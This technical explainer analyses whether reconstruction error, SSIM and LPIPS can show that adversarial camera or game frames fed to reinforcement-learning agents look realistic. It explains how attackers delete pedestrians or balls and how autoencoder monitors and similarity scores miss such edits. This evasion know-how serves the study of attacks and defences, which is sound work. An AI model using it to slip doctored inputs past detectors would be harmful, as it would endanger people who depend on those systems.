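# Reconstruction error, SSIM and LPIPS as tests of whether adversarial observations look realistic

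## What it means for an adversarial observation to look realistic

An adversarial observation is an input that an attacker has altered or generated to make an automated system decide wrongly. Researchers first studied such inputs in image classification, where a change too faint for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel a photograph. Reinforcement learning agents that act on images have the same weakness. Such an agent receives a stream of images and chooses an action after each one, based on what it has learned from rewards. Most attacks on these agents have added noise to the image, and researchers judged an attack's subtlety by the size of the noise. An attacker can now use an image generator to replace the whole picture, and the size of the change is then a poor guide to whether the result would pass as real.

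Researchers use three scores to judge whether an adversarial observation looks realistic. Reconstruction error is the distance between an image and the copy of it made by an autoencoder, a neural network trained on clean images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the local brightness, contrast and correlation of two images. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images. Papers report these scores as evidence that an attack is "realistic" or "stealthy", but they use those words for several different claims.

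### An agent, an attacker and a missing pedestrian

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, an attack that generates false frames with a diffusion model. To introduce the attack, the paper describes a driving agent that uses frames from a front camera to decide whether to brake. A pedestrian is on the crosswalk ahead. An attacker who controls the link between the camera and the agent deletes the pedestrian from the frame, fills in the road behind him and sends the altered frame to the agent, which drives forward.

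The attacker changes only the image the agent sees. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalises this setting. The agent picks its action from the altered observation, while the environment moves on from the true state. If the altered image hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car, the pedestrian is still in the road and the car hits him. Sun and colleagues assume a strong attacker who knows the agent's decision rule and defences and has the clean frame (the image the environment produces) at every step, while the agent sees only what the attacker passes on.

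Such an attacker has a practical reason to care how the frame looks. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Illusory Attacks* that detection may trigger a security response, so capable attackers put a high priority on avoiding it. In a car, the response might be to return control to a human driver. If a false frame arouses suspicion early enough, the attack fails, even if the frame would have badly misled the agent.

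### Perturbation budgets

The older convention used a single number, the perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so a budget of 15/255 lets each pixel change by up to 15 levels, or about 6 per cent of the range. The largest change to any pixel is called the L-infinity norm of the perturbation. Related norms count the altered pixels or add up all the alterations. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that most methods for crafting adversarial images use some such norm as a proxy for human perception.

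A budget also makes the problem tractable. Without one, an attacker could show the agent anything, which could make the problem trivial. The budget gives the defender information too. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) adopts the usual assumption that the true state lies within the budget of the observed one, so a defender can reason about a small neighbourhood of possible true states.

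Deleting a pedestrian can require larger pixel changes than a small budget allows. Suppose his coat has a brightness of 40 and the road behind him 120. Painting him out changes those pixels by 80 levels, which exceeds a budget of 15/255. Raising the budget to 80/255 would allow the deletion, but it would also allow noise of 80 levels across the entire frame. Both frames have the same maximum pixel change, though only the first could pass for a photograph. Even a budget of 15/255 doesn't guarantee a subtle change. In the camera frames that Sun and colleagues show, noise at that level is plainly visible, and the pedestrians are still there.

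Changing the norm replaces one problem with another. Under a norm that adds up changes over the whole image, deleting a small, distant figure counts as a small change, even when that figure is the only thing the agent needed to know about. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that removing a few important edges can change what people see while barely changing the image under the norm, whereas a slight rotation, which people barely notice, produces a large change. Choosing a better limit doesn't help either, because the images at any fixed distance from an original include some that are obviously different and others that take a viewer a long time to tell apart from it, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018).

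### Five questions in two words

Gilmer and colleagues also asked whether attackers need to stay close to an original input. They distinguish attackers who must make a change that no person could detect from those who need only supply a "non-suspicious" input, meaning one that would look real to a person. Their example of the second kind is a banned visitor who wears a mask to get past a guard. The difference between the mask and his own face matters only if the guard saw his face beforehand. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker's input would have to be indistinguishable from the original, but did not find a compelling example.

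Like the guard, the driving agent has no clean frame to compare with the doctored one. It does have earlier frames, which the guard lacked, and it may have a detector running beside it. Calling the doctored frame realistic or stealthy could therefore mean at least five things.

An adversarial observation is *realistic* if the environment could have produced it. More precisely, Sun and colleagues call a frame valid if the environment can reach the state it shows under some way of acting, and realistic if it lies within a small distance of a valid frame. A frame showing an empty crosswalk is realistic because the simulator often shows empty crosswalks. So is a genuine frame recorded on the same street last week. A frame can therefore be realistic whether or not it matches the current scene. A visibly noisy frame tends to be unrealistic, even if it shows every pedestrian in the right place.

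*Faithfulness* is closeness to the clean frame that the false one replaces. The driving agent in Sun and colleagues' experiments works from a greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in all. A pedestrian who fills 70 of them takes up one per cent of the frame, so an attacker can erase the pedestrian and leave the other 99 per cent unchanged. Sun and colleagues count such a frame as more faithful than one that replaces the whole scene with the view from beyond the crosswalk, though both lead to the same collision. A faithful frame in this sense resembles the true one over most of its area, but it can still be false in the one place that determines whether the car should brake.

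Realism can also require *history consistency*, meaning that the frame could plausibly follow the ones before it. If a man is halfway across the road in one frame and gone in the next, each image is fine alone, but the sequence is impossible. Sun and colleagues concede that such abrupt disappearances are a weakness of the version of their attack that deletes objects. An attacker can avoid an abrupt change by removing the man from the moment he steps into view, or by inventing a whole journey in which each false frame follows from the previous one, until the agent appears to have left the crosswalk behind. The invented journey is consistent with everything the agent has received but very different from what is happening on the road.

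Franzmeyer and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which observations must also occur as often as they would without an attack. In their worked example, an environment starts in one of two situations, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. An attacker who always shows the victim the wrong situation reverses those proportions, and a victim who keeps count over many episodes can notice. In driving, the equivalent would be a camera that never shows anybody at a busy crosswalk over a hundred trips. Each frame would be realistic and each trip possible, but the victim could detect the attack by comparing the trips.

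Gilmer and colleagues remark that whether a person notices an adversarial change depends on how long they have to look and whether they are motivated to look for differences. It depends at least as much on what they can see. An engineer who receives only a frame from which a man has been removed will see nothing wrong. The same engineer will probably notice that the man is missing if given the clean frame as well, and a passenger can see him directly through the windscreen. Results from one of these situations do not carry over to the others, and writers who use the word "imperceptible" rarely say which one they mean.

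The last question is whether a given detector would flag the frame. A detector computes a statistic for each input and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold by running the detector on clean inputs and fixing the false-positive rate, the share of those inputs that may raise a false alarm. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) does this for SelfOracle, a monitor for self-driving cars, and mentions one in a thousand and one in ten thousand as possible rates. For a camera that delivers twenty frames a second, these would mean a false alarm every fifty seconds or about every eight minutes, if each frame could trigger one. Drivers will not tolerate many false alarms, but a stricter threshold misses more real trouble. *DeepGuard* (2021), which describes a similar monitor, found that the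 monitor caught practically nothing at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and settled on 5 per cent.

"Undetected" thus means only that one statistic did not cross one threshold. A detector that examines each frame separately cannot catch a man who vanishes between two frames, and one that compares neighbouring frames will accept an invented journey if it is smooth. Detectors can also flag frames that are real and accurate. SelfOracle is designed to warn of driving conditions unlike those in its training data, such as heavy rain at night, so such an alarm can be correct.

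### Scores with and without the clean frame

SelfOracle's statistic comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The list is usually far too short to record every pixel, so training pushes the network to rely on regularities the training images share, such as where the road lies, how lane markings converge and what the sky tends to look like. If the training images are all clean frames from one environment, the designers hope that the network will reproduce familiar frames almost exactly and strange ones less accurately. The reconstruction error measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original.

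Computing reconstruction error does not require the clean version of the frame under test. The developer needs clean frames to train the autoencoder, but a defender can then compute the error on each frame as it arrives while the car is driving. Stocco and colleagues consider both this single-frame design and one that predicts the current frame from several previous frames. Both errors are called reconstruction error, but they measure different things, because a frame that is ordinary on its own may be a poor continuation of the frames before it. Papers on attacks mostly use the term for the single-frame error.

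SSIM and LPIPS are full-reference scores, which means they can only be computed by comparing an image with its original. They entered this field as replacements for the pixel norm. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) considered fifteen full-reference measures as replacements because, they argued, the norms do not correlate with human judgement. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) list SSIM as one measure of how imperceptible an adversarial image is in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes an earlier proposal to limit attackers by LPIPS instead of a pixel budget.

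Comparing an adversarial image with the original was a natural step for image classifiers, because the evaluator always has the original. Sun and colleagues, who report both SSIM and LPIPS, note that an agent under attack cannot compute either score while it is running, since it never receives the clean frame. If it did, it would hardly need a similarity score, because it could act on the clean frame instead. Researchers can use the scores to evaluate an attack afterwards, and so can the attacker, who has both images. But the scores are not a defence, and a good value on either does not mean that a defender would have been fooled.

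Researchers usually treat reconstruction error as a measure of realism. Sun and colleagues explicitly use it as a stand-in for the distance to the nearest frame the environment could produce, which they have no practical way to calculate. Detectors also use reconstruction error, so it is easy to assume that a frame is realistic because one detector did not flag it. SSIM and LPIPS have been interpreted in two ways. Work on classifiers uses them to estimate whether a person comparing the original and altered images would notice the change, while Sun and colleagues' work on agents uses them to estimate faithfulness. None of the three measures history consistency when computed one frame at a time, so Sun and colleagues add the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much brightness must be moved, and how far, to turn one frame into the next.

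## Mathematical analysis of autoencoder reconstruction error

Sun and colleagues cannot calculate how far a false frame lies from the nearest frame the environment could produce, so they use reconstruction error instead. This works only if an autoencoder trained on clean frames reconstructs everything else badly. A proof shows that this condition can fail completely for the simplest autoencoders, and experiments have found the same failure in more complicated ones.

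### What the score measures

Treat an image x as a list of n pixel values, call the short list of numbers that the encoder makes from it its code, and write AE(x) for the decoder's copy. The reconstruction error is the straight-line distance, or l2 distance, between x and AE(x):

R(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖₂ = √[(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

Here x̂₁ is the first pixel of the copy, x̂₂ the second, and so on. *ARES* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, 2022) leaves out the square root. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) also leaves it out and divides by n, which gives the mean squared error. All three versions rank images of the same size in the same order, but their values are on different scales.

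The argument for treating R(x) as a distance from the valid images starts from their rarity. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels is meaningless static. Goodge and colleagues state the usual assumption that the data lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A decoder that works from short codes can likewise output only a limited set of images, known as its range. Training on clean frames moves the range towards them, because the error on a clean frame is small only if the range passes close to it. If the range matched the valid images exactly, and the autoencoder always returned the member of its range nearest to x, R(x) would equal the distance from x to the nearest valid image, which is the quantity Sun and colleagues want.

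Even a rough estimate of that distance would be useful to a defender, because it requires neither the clean original of the frame being tested nor examples or predictions of attacks. A simulator can supply as many training frames as the defender needs. MagNet, a defence for image classifiers, uses reconstruction error in this way.

Reconstruction error often does detect abnormal inputs. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained a separate autoencoder on each of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small handwritten numerals, and tested whether the error distinguished that digit from the other nine. One of their measures was AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random abnormal input as more suspicious than a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The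 autoencoder trained only on 1s reached an AUROC of 0.999.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose images have only two pixels, and in every clean image both have the same brightness, between 0 and 1. Plotted on a graph, the clean images form a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). An autoencoder can compress an image into one number, the average of its two pixels, and rebuild it by setting both pixels to that average, which leaves every clean image unchanged.

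The image (1, 0.9) has an average of 0.95, so its copy is (0.95, 0.95) and its error is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07. This is exactly its distance to the nearest clean image, which is also (0.95, 0.95). The image (50, 50) has an average of 50, so its copy is (50, 50) and its error is 0, even though the nearest clean image, (1, 1), is about 69 units away. So (50, 50) is more normal than (1, 0.9) when judged by reconstruction error, although only (1, 0.9) is close to a clean image.

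The autoencoder has learned only that the two pixels in a clean image match. It hasn't learned how bright they get, because nothing in training penalised it for copying brighter pixels. R(x) therefore measures the distance to the infinite diagonal, while realism depends on the distance to one short segment of it. A low error shows that an image has the regularities the autoencoder uses for compression, but the image may still be impossible for some other reason.

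The same result holds for valid pixel values, so the example doesn't depend on a pixel fifty times brighter than white, which no camera produces. If the clean images ran only from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.4), the all-white image (1, 1) would also have an error of 0.

### Zero error far from the training data

Denouden and colleagues encountered this problem in 2018 with an autoencoder trained on 0s, which had a code of 16 numbers. They displayed a selection of other digits that it copied well. A person could easily see that these were not 0s, but each had a lower error than at least 48 per cent of the 0s in the test set, so no threshold could catch them all without also flagging about half of the genuine 0s. These digits were exceptions, since the autoencoder's overall AUROC was 0.979. Denouden and colleagues suspected that such images lay close to the decoder's range but far from the part of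 it that the training digits occupied, as (50, 50) does in the example.

Bouman and Heskes revisited older mathematics that shows why this happens. They began with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the clean data vary most and rebuilds each input from its components along those directions. If the directions are the columns of a matrix V, and the average clean image is subtracted from every image, then the rebuilt copy of x is VVᵀx. The columns are perpendicular and have length one, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. An image a = Vc, which is a sum of the directions with any weights c, therefore has the copy VVᵀVc = Vc = a, and its reconstruction error is exactly zero.

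The weights can be arbitrarily large. Moving outwards along the directions in V from a clean image at the outer edge of the data can therefore produce an image arbitrarily far from every clean image, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. A linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder only multiply and add, learns the same directions when training fully succeeds, so the proof also applies to it.

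Bouman and Heskes have a weaker result for the non-linear autoencoders used in practice. Many of these use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. For clean data on a diagonal, a small ReLU network can learn the linear solution and fail in the same way. They offer an explanation for the general case but do not prove it. Beyond the training data, there may be no more units that switch on or off, so the network would behave like a linear one from there outwards.

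Their experiments fit that explanation. They trained small ReLU networks on points in a plane and mapped the reconstruction error across it. With one cluster of training points, the error was lower in an area well outside the cluster than across much of the cluster itself, a failure of extrapolation. With two clusters, the network also copied points in the empty gap between them, a failure of interpolation. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, largely fixed the extrapolation failure but left a band of low error between the clusters.

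Bouman and Heskes then trained an image autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of two numbers so that they could inspect every region of the code space. They decoded each point on a grid into an image, fed the image back in and measured its reconstruction error. One point outside the area used by the training digits produced a shape with some digit-like strokes that was not a 4, 5 or 7. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 8.47. A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, produced a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 1.61.

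Those gaps are very large, but Bouman and Heskes searched for these images deliberately and generated them with the decoder, so the images lie in the decoder's range by construction. AEROBLADE, a detector of AI-generated images, uses a related fact and treats a low reconstruction error as a sign that an image is fake. The Bouman and Heskes experiment proves that badly wrong images with tiny errors exist, but it doesn't show how often an attack would produce one by accident.

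The failure also varied with the choice of digits and the random numbers used to start training, and some low-error regions vanished after one round of training and returned after the next. One region outside the bulk of the data contained an unusually slanted 1, which an autoencoder should accept. A developer who has only clean images cannot reliably tell whether their autoencoder fails in this way. Bouman and Heskes advise searching for badly wrong images with low errors before relying on reconstruction error, and an attacker with access to the autoencoder could run the same search.

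### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, September 2026) treats these failures as one of two opposite ways in which a decoder's range can miss the valid images. The paper considers clean data of several kinds and calls all of these data together the *union*. It borrows two other terms from order theory. The *join* is the smallest flat space that contains every kind, and so includes every blend of them. The *meet* is whatever all the kinds have in common.

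Take images with three pixels. Clean images of one kind have the form (a, 0, 0), with only the first pixel lit, and those of the other kind have the form (0, b, 0). The union is two lines that cross at the all-black image. The join is the entire plane in which the third pixel is 0. The meet is the all-black image alone. The distances for three test images are:

| Image | To the join | To the union | To the meet |
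|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), a clean image | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (3, 3, 0), a blend of both kinds | 0 | 3 | 4.2 |
| (0, 0, 3), unlike either kind | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An ideal detector would use the distances to the union. If the autoencoder's range has grown to fill the join, the blend has zero error and goes undetected, which Yamaç and colleagues call join blindness. Suppose a driving agent's autoencoder has trained on daytime and night-time frames. If its range fills the join, it could accurately reconstruct an impossible frame with a midday sky above a road lit by headlights. Frames unlike either kind would still raise the error, so a few spot checks with very strange images could falsely reassure the developer.

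If the range has shrunk towards the meet (meet preference), the clean image itself has a high error, which causes false alarms. The driving autoencoder would keep the layout of the road, which day and night frames share, and lose the detail specific to each. Yamaç and colleagues show when this happens in a linear autoencoder whose code is too short. Their model has M equally common kinds of data, so a feature specific to one kind appears in only one image out of M. The autoencoder keeps the shared features first whenever their variance exceeds 1/M of the variance of the specific ones. With ten kinds of scene, it can keep a shared feature over a specific one that has nine times the variance within its own kind.

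A linear autoencoder cannot avoid both of these failures at once. Its range is always flat, so a range that contains both lines must contain the whole plane. In a toy experiment by Yamaç and colleagues, a linear autoencoder with enough capacity to cover two kinds of clean data reconstructed blends as accurately as clean points, with an AUROC of 0.456. One with too little capacity reconstructed everything badly and scored 0.422. A ReLU autoencoder fitted the two kinds closely and scored 1.000.

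This analysis assumes that the autoencoder returns the nearest image in its range, which real autoencoders need not do. Because AE(x) is in the range, the error cannot be smaller than the distance from x to the range, but it can be much larger, even for a valid frame, if the encoder maps x to a poor code. Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that a real range also need not lie between the meet and the join. Their account is best used as a guide to which failure to look for.

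The analysis does explain some results on images. Yamaç and colleagues repeated Bouman and Heskes' test with 4s, 5s and 7s as the normal digits and all others as abnormal. Lengthening the autoencoder's code from two numbers to nine raised the AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, so the original code had been too short. With the longer code, the error on 8s was large, but the error on 1s was small, which made 1s hard to detect as abnormal. This was apparently because a 1 lies close to the range that covers the three normal digits.

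Yamaç and colleagues also ran photographs through a variational autoencoder, a common type that forces its codes to follow a simple statistical distribution. It kept the broad shapes but lost fine detail. Its squared error on strongly blurred photographs, which have little fine detail to lose, was about one-ninth of its error on sharp ones. A detector based on that error would therefore rate the blurred photographs as more normal than the sharp ones.

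### Long codes, complex images and small objects

A longer code helped Yamaç and colleagues on MNIST, but an autoencoder whose code has as many numbers as the image has pixels could learn to copy any input. Performance can fall well before the code reaches that length. In the 2018 experiments, an autoencoder trained on 2s had an AUROC of 0.900 with a code of four numbers and 0.696 with a code of 64. Yamaç and colleagues' plain autoencoder for photographs illustrates the problem with copying. It reproduced sharp and strongly blurred pictures almost equally well, and its AUROC averaged only 0.568 across seven blur tests. Its AUROC on random noise was 1.000, so a developer who tested it only with noise would have missed this weakness.

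Shortening an autoencoder's code does not reliably prevent it from reconstructing abnormal inputs well. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025) tried to find unusual particle jets in data simulated for the CMS detector at CERN. A plain autoencoder did no better than guessing, even when the physicists cut its code from six numbers to five, four, three and two. Its performance had improved early in training, then declined as it became better at copying both normal and abnormal jets.

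Even when an autoencoder copies only what it should, it copies some normal images better than others. When Goodge and colleagues trained one on all ten MNIST digits, an error of 0.06 was high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8. A single threshold at 0.06 would therefore flag many ordinary 2s and 8s and miss badly distorted 1s. Goodge and colleagues attribute this problem to the squared error, which is a sensible measure of how improbable an image is only if the errors on all normal images have the same spread. Detection gets worse as the normal data becomes more varied. The error's average AUROC fell from 0.970 with one digit as normal and nine as abnormal to 0.800 with nine as normal and one as abnormal.

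Simple images tend to have low reconstruction errors whether or not they are normal. The CMS physicists call this complexity bias and warn that an autoencoder can miss abnormal inputs that are simpler than its training data. An attacker who deletes a pedestrian and fills in plain road simplifies the frame, so the bias makes the attack harder to detect.

The size of the pedestrian also matters, because R(x) adds up squared errors over the whole frame. In the driving example, the pedestrian filled 70 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84-by-84 frame. If the autoencoder is usually off by 3 brightness levels per pixel, R(x) is 252. If the attacker paints out the pedestrian clumsily and the error on those 70 pixels grows to 10 levels each, R(x) rises to about 264, or 5 per cent. A clean frame that was slightly harder to reconstruct, with an average error of 3.15 levels instead of 3, would have about the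 same score. If the attacker fills in the road well, R(x) may not rise at all.

Training makes this problem worse because it usually minimises the same sum. Failing to reproduce a small figure adds little to the sum, so the autoencoder may never learn to draw one. It would then reconstruct a doctored frame of an empty road more accurately than the true frame with a man in it, and the true frame would look more suspicious.

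### Remedies

An image far from the training data can have zero reconstruction error, so Denouden and colleagues added a second term to the score, the Mahalanobis distance between the image's code and the average code of the training images. This distance is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the numbers in the code. In the two-pixel example, suppose the clean images are spread evenly along the diagonal. Their codes average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the code of (50, 50) is about 170 standard deviations from the average, which makes the image easy to detect despite its zero reconstruction error.

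On MNIST, the combined score beat plain reconstruction error for eight of the ten digits. The AUROC rose from 0.778 to 0.836 for 8s but fell from 0.920 to 0.802 for 5s. The combined score deals with extrapolation but does little about interpolation. If the clean data form two clusters, the average code may lie in the gap between them, and an impossible blend of the two will then seem especially typical. Bouman and Heskes add that very different images can have nearly the same code, in which case no distance between codes will separate them.

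Goodge and colleagues addressed the uneven errors with ARES, which finds the ten training images whose codes are closest to that of the new image and subtracts their median error from its own. An error of 0.1 therefore counts as high if the neighbours' median is 0.02 but normal if it is 0.06. ARES then adds a term that grows when the code lies in a sparsely populated region. With nine MNIST digits as normal, ARES raised the AUROC from 0.800 to 0.933. The improvement depends on clean training data, because the AUROC dropped to 0.524, barely better than guessing, when abnormal images made up 1 per cent of the training set. A developer who takes frames from a simulator can keep abnormal images out, but one who records them from cameras in use may not be able to.

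Yamaç and colleagues try to narrow the autoencoder's range. They apply controlled damage to clean images and train the autoencoder to output the clean version, penalising outputs that stay too close to the damaged one. In 16 tests on degraded photographs, this raised the average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929. The tests included rain and underwater haze, which were not in the training. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only the neighbourhoods that the training damage reaches, and blur and sensor noise are very different from the clean removal of a pedestrian.

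The CMS physicists' Wasserstein normalised autoencoder goes furthest, because its training controls the error away from the data as well as on it. It assigns each input x a probability proportional to exp(−error). Probabilities must add up to one, so a low error in a region without data takes probability away from the real data. During training, samples are drawn from this distribution by moving points step by step towards lower error, with some random noise. The autoencoder is then adjusted to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the samples and the clean data, this time with data points in place of brightness. If the autoencoder accurately reconstructs inputs unlike the training data, samples gather around those inputs, the distance grows and training raises their error.

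The method separated the unusual jets from ordinary ones where the plain autoencoder had failed, and it reduced the complexity bias. It adds no computation after training, but calculating the Wasserstein distance took about 90 per cent of the computing time for each training batch. The distance would be much harder to estimate for images. The CMS Collaboration described each jet with eight numbers, and it notes that the error in the estimated distance can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. At that rate, halving the error takes 256 times as many samples for a jet. For a frame of 7,056 pixels, it would take 2^7,056 times as many if the frames varied in that many independent ways. The CMS Collaboration proposes a faster approximation that compares the data along one line at a time, but its experiments used only jets.

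## Mathematical analysis of SSIM and LPIPS

An impossible image can have a reconstruction error of zero because the error measures only the difference between the image and the autoencoder's copy of it. SSIM avoids this problem by comparing the image with the clean frame, and it reaches its maximum of 1 only when the two are identical. SSIM values below 1 are harder to interpret because SSIM, like LPIPS, reduces all the differences between two frames to one number, and each metric's formula determines which differences count as large.

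### How SSIM compares two images

Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced SSIM in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004) to predict how people would rate a damaged photograph. At the time, researchers mostly measured damage by the mean squared error between the damaged photograph and the original. To show the weakness of this measure, Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210. Shifting the overall brightness did little harm, while blur and heavy compression spoiled the picture. SSIM distinguished these cases, with values of 0.99 for the brightness shift, 0.71 for the blur and 0.69 for the compression.

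The calculation starts with a small window at the same place in both images. Write μ₁ and μ₂ for the average brightness in the two windows, and σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations, which measure contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ is positive when the pixels that are brighter than average in one window tend to be brighter than average in the other. Three terms compare the windows:

- brightness: (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)
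- contrast: (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)
- structure: (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

Each term equals 1 when the windows match in that respect. The structure term can be negative, for example when one window is a photographic negative of the other. The local SSIM is the product of all three terms. Setting C₃ to half of C₂ simplifies it to:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

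The constants keep the result stable in dark or flat areas, where the denominators would otherwise be close to zero. Wang and colleagues set C₁ to (0.01L)² and C₂ to (0.03L)², where L is the range of pixel values. With pixels from 0 to 1, C₁ is 0.0001 and C₂ is 0.0009. They called 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" but found that changing them made little difference in their experiments.

SSIM is computed within an 11 by 11 pixel window that moves across the image one pixel at a time. Gaussian weights make pixels near the window's centre count more than those near its edge. The SSIM of the whole image is the average of the local values.

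When the two windows have the same average brightness, the formula becomes:

local SSIM = 1 − MSE / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

where MSE is the mean squared error inside the window. Local SSIM is then a pixel error measured against the contrast already present, so noise lowers the score much more in a clear sky than in the leaves of a tree. This fits human vision, since strong texture hides noise. But *Understanding SSIM* (2020) disputes that SSIM models perception, partly because of its close relation to the mean squared error. It cites tests by Dosselman and Yang in which one measure, computed locally, accounted for at least 93 per cent of the variation in the other. The boat photographs show that the two can still differ widely over a whole image. Even so, SSIM compares pixels at matching positions and has no representation of a boat or a pedestrian.

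The brightness term can heavily penalise small changes in dark images because it depends more on the ratio of the two images' average brightness than on the difference. Wang and colleagues cite Weber's law, the finding that people notice relative changes in brightness. *Understanding SSIM* objects that this law describes how something looks against its background within one image, not how two separate images compare. A uniform grey of 26 levels out of 255 has an SSIM of only 0.01 against pure black, while the same 26-level difference starting from mid-grey gives 0.98. Raising pure black by 2 levels, which is hard to see, lowers SSIM to 0.62. In a game with a black background, a barely visible change can therefore produce a poor score.

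### A noisy frame and a missing ball

In a game such as Pong, the agent moves a bat to return a ball. Suppose a frame has 84 by 84 pixels with values from 0 to 1, a plain background of 0.3 and a ball of 0.9 that covers 2 by 4 pixels. One attacker adds noise that makes about half the pixels brighter by 15/255 and the rest darker by the same amount. Another paints over the ball with background grey. For simplicity, this example weights every pixel in SSIM's 11-by-11 window equally.

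In a flat part of the frame, the clean window has no variance, so its covariance with the noisy window is zero. The noise has a variance of (15/255)² = 0.00346 and barely changes the average brightness. The local SSIM is therefore:

0.0009 / (0.00346 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.21

Most of the frame is flat, so the mean SSIM of the noisy frame is only slightly higher.

For the missing ball, the window has 74 × 74 = 5,476 positions and overlaps the ball in 12 × 14 = 168 of them, or about 3 per cent. Everywhere else the two frames are identical and the local SSIM is 1. Where the window overlaps the ball, the altered frame is flat, so the covariance is again zero. SSIM can be negative only if the covariance is negative (*DSSIM*, 2022). The local SSIM at these positions is therefore at least zero, and even if it were zero at all 168, the mean SSIM would be 5,308 / 5,476, or about 0.97.

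The l2 distance, the straight-line distance used for reconstruction error, also ranks the missing ball as the smaller change. It is 84 × 15/255 ≈ 4.9 for the noise and √8 × 0.6 ≈ 1.7 for the ball. The table adds three other changes for comparison:

| Change to the frame | Largest pixel change | l2 distance | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 15 levels | 0.06 | 4.9 | about 0.2 |
| Noise of 2 levels | 0.008 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
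| Ball moved to another flat area | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.94 |
| Ball deleted | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.97 |
| Noise of 1 level | 0.004 | 0.3 | 0.98 |

Deleting the ball lowers SSIM less than adding noise of 2 levels out of 255 does. Moving the ball lowers SSIM about twice as much as deleting it, because the frames then differ both where the ball was and where it is now. Only the largest pixel change, which a perturbation budget limits, is greater for the missing ball than for the heavy noise.

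The noise leaves the ball visible. It may still mislead an undefended agent, but Sun and colleagues found this kind of noise largely ineffective against a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean up each frame. Removing the ball leaves the agent with nothing to aim at and can decide the game, yet it scores much better than the noise.

Sun and colleagues formally define faithfulness by replacing each observed frame with the nearest frame the environment could produce, then measuring the l2 distance to the true frame. Because the replacement step is hard to compute, they use SSIM and LPIPS instead. For the noisy frame, the nearest possible frame is probably the clean one, so the distance would be close to zero. A frame without a ball may itself be possible, for example just after a point, and it would then keep its distance of 1.7. The noisy frame is therefore more faithful by the formal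 definition, but SSIM ranks the two frames in the opposite order.

The bell-shaped window gives almost the same results as the uniform one. The noise still scores about 0.21 in flat areas, and the ball still falls inside only 168 windows. A textured background could produce negative local SSIM values around the missing ball, but even −1 in all 168 windows would leave a mean of 0.94. Texture has a larger effect on the noise's score. Where the clean window has a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise gives a local SSIM of 0.96. Real game frames contain some texture, which may help explain why Sun and colleagues report higher means for noise with this budget on the game Freeway, from 0.59 to 0.75 depending on the attack.

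SSIM is more sensitive to small objects than a count of altered pixels. The ball fills 0.1 per cent of the frame but affects 3 per cent of the windows. A pedestrian 14 pixels high and 5 wide fills 1 per cent of the frame and affects 6.6 per cent of the windows, so deleting him from a flat background could lower the mean SSIM to about 0.93. The effect depends on image size because the window is always 11 pixels wide, which is 13 per cent of the width of an 84-pixel frame. Wang and colleagues checked SSIM against human ratings of compressed photographs, typically 768 pixels wide. They halved the width before computing SSIM, so the window spanned about 3 per cent of it.

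Different constants can also give the same pair of frames different scores. Guo and colleagues give C₁ as 0.01 and C₂ as 0.03, without squaring them or scaling them to the pixel range. With pixels from 0 to 1, those constants would raise the score of the 15-level noise in a flat area from 0.21 to 0.90. With pixels from 0 to 255, they would lower it almost to zero. Comparing SSIM values from two papers therefore requires knowing the constants and pixel range each paper used.

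### How LPIPS works

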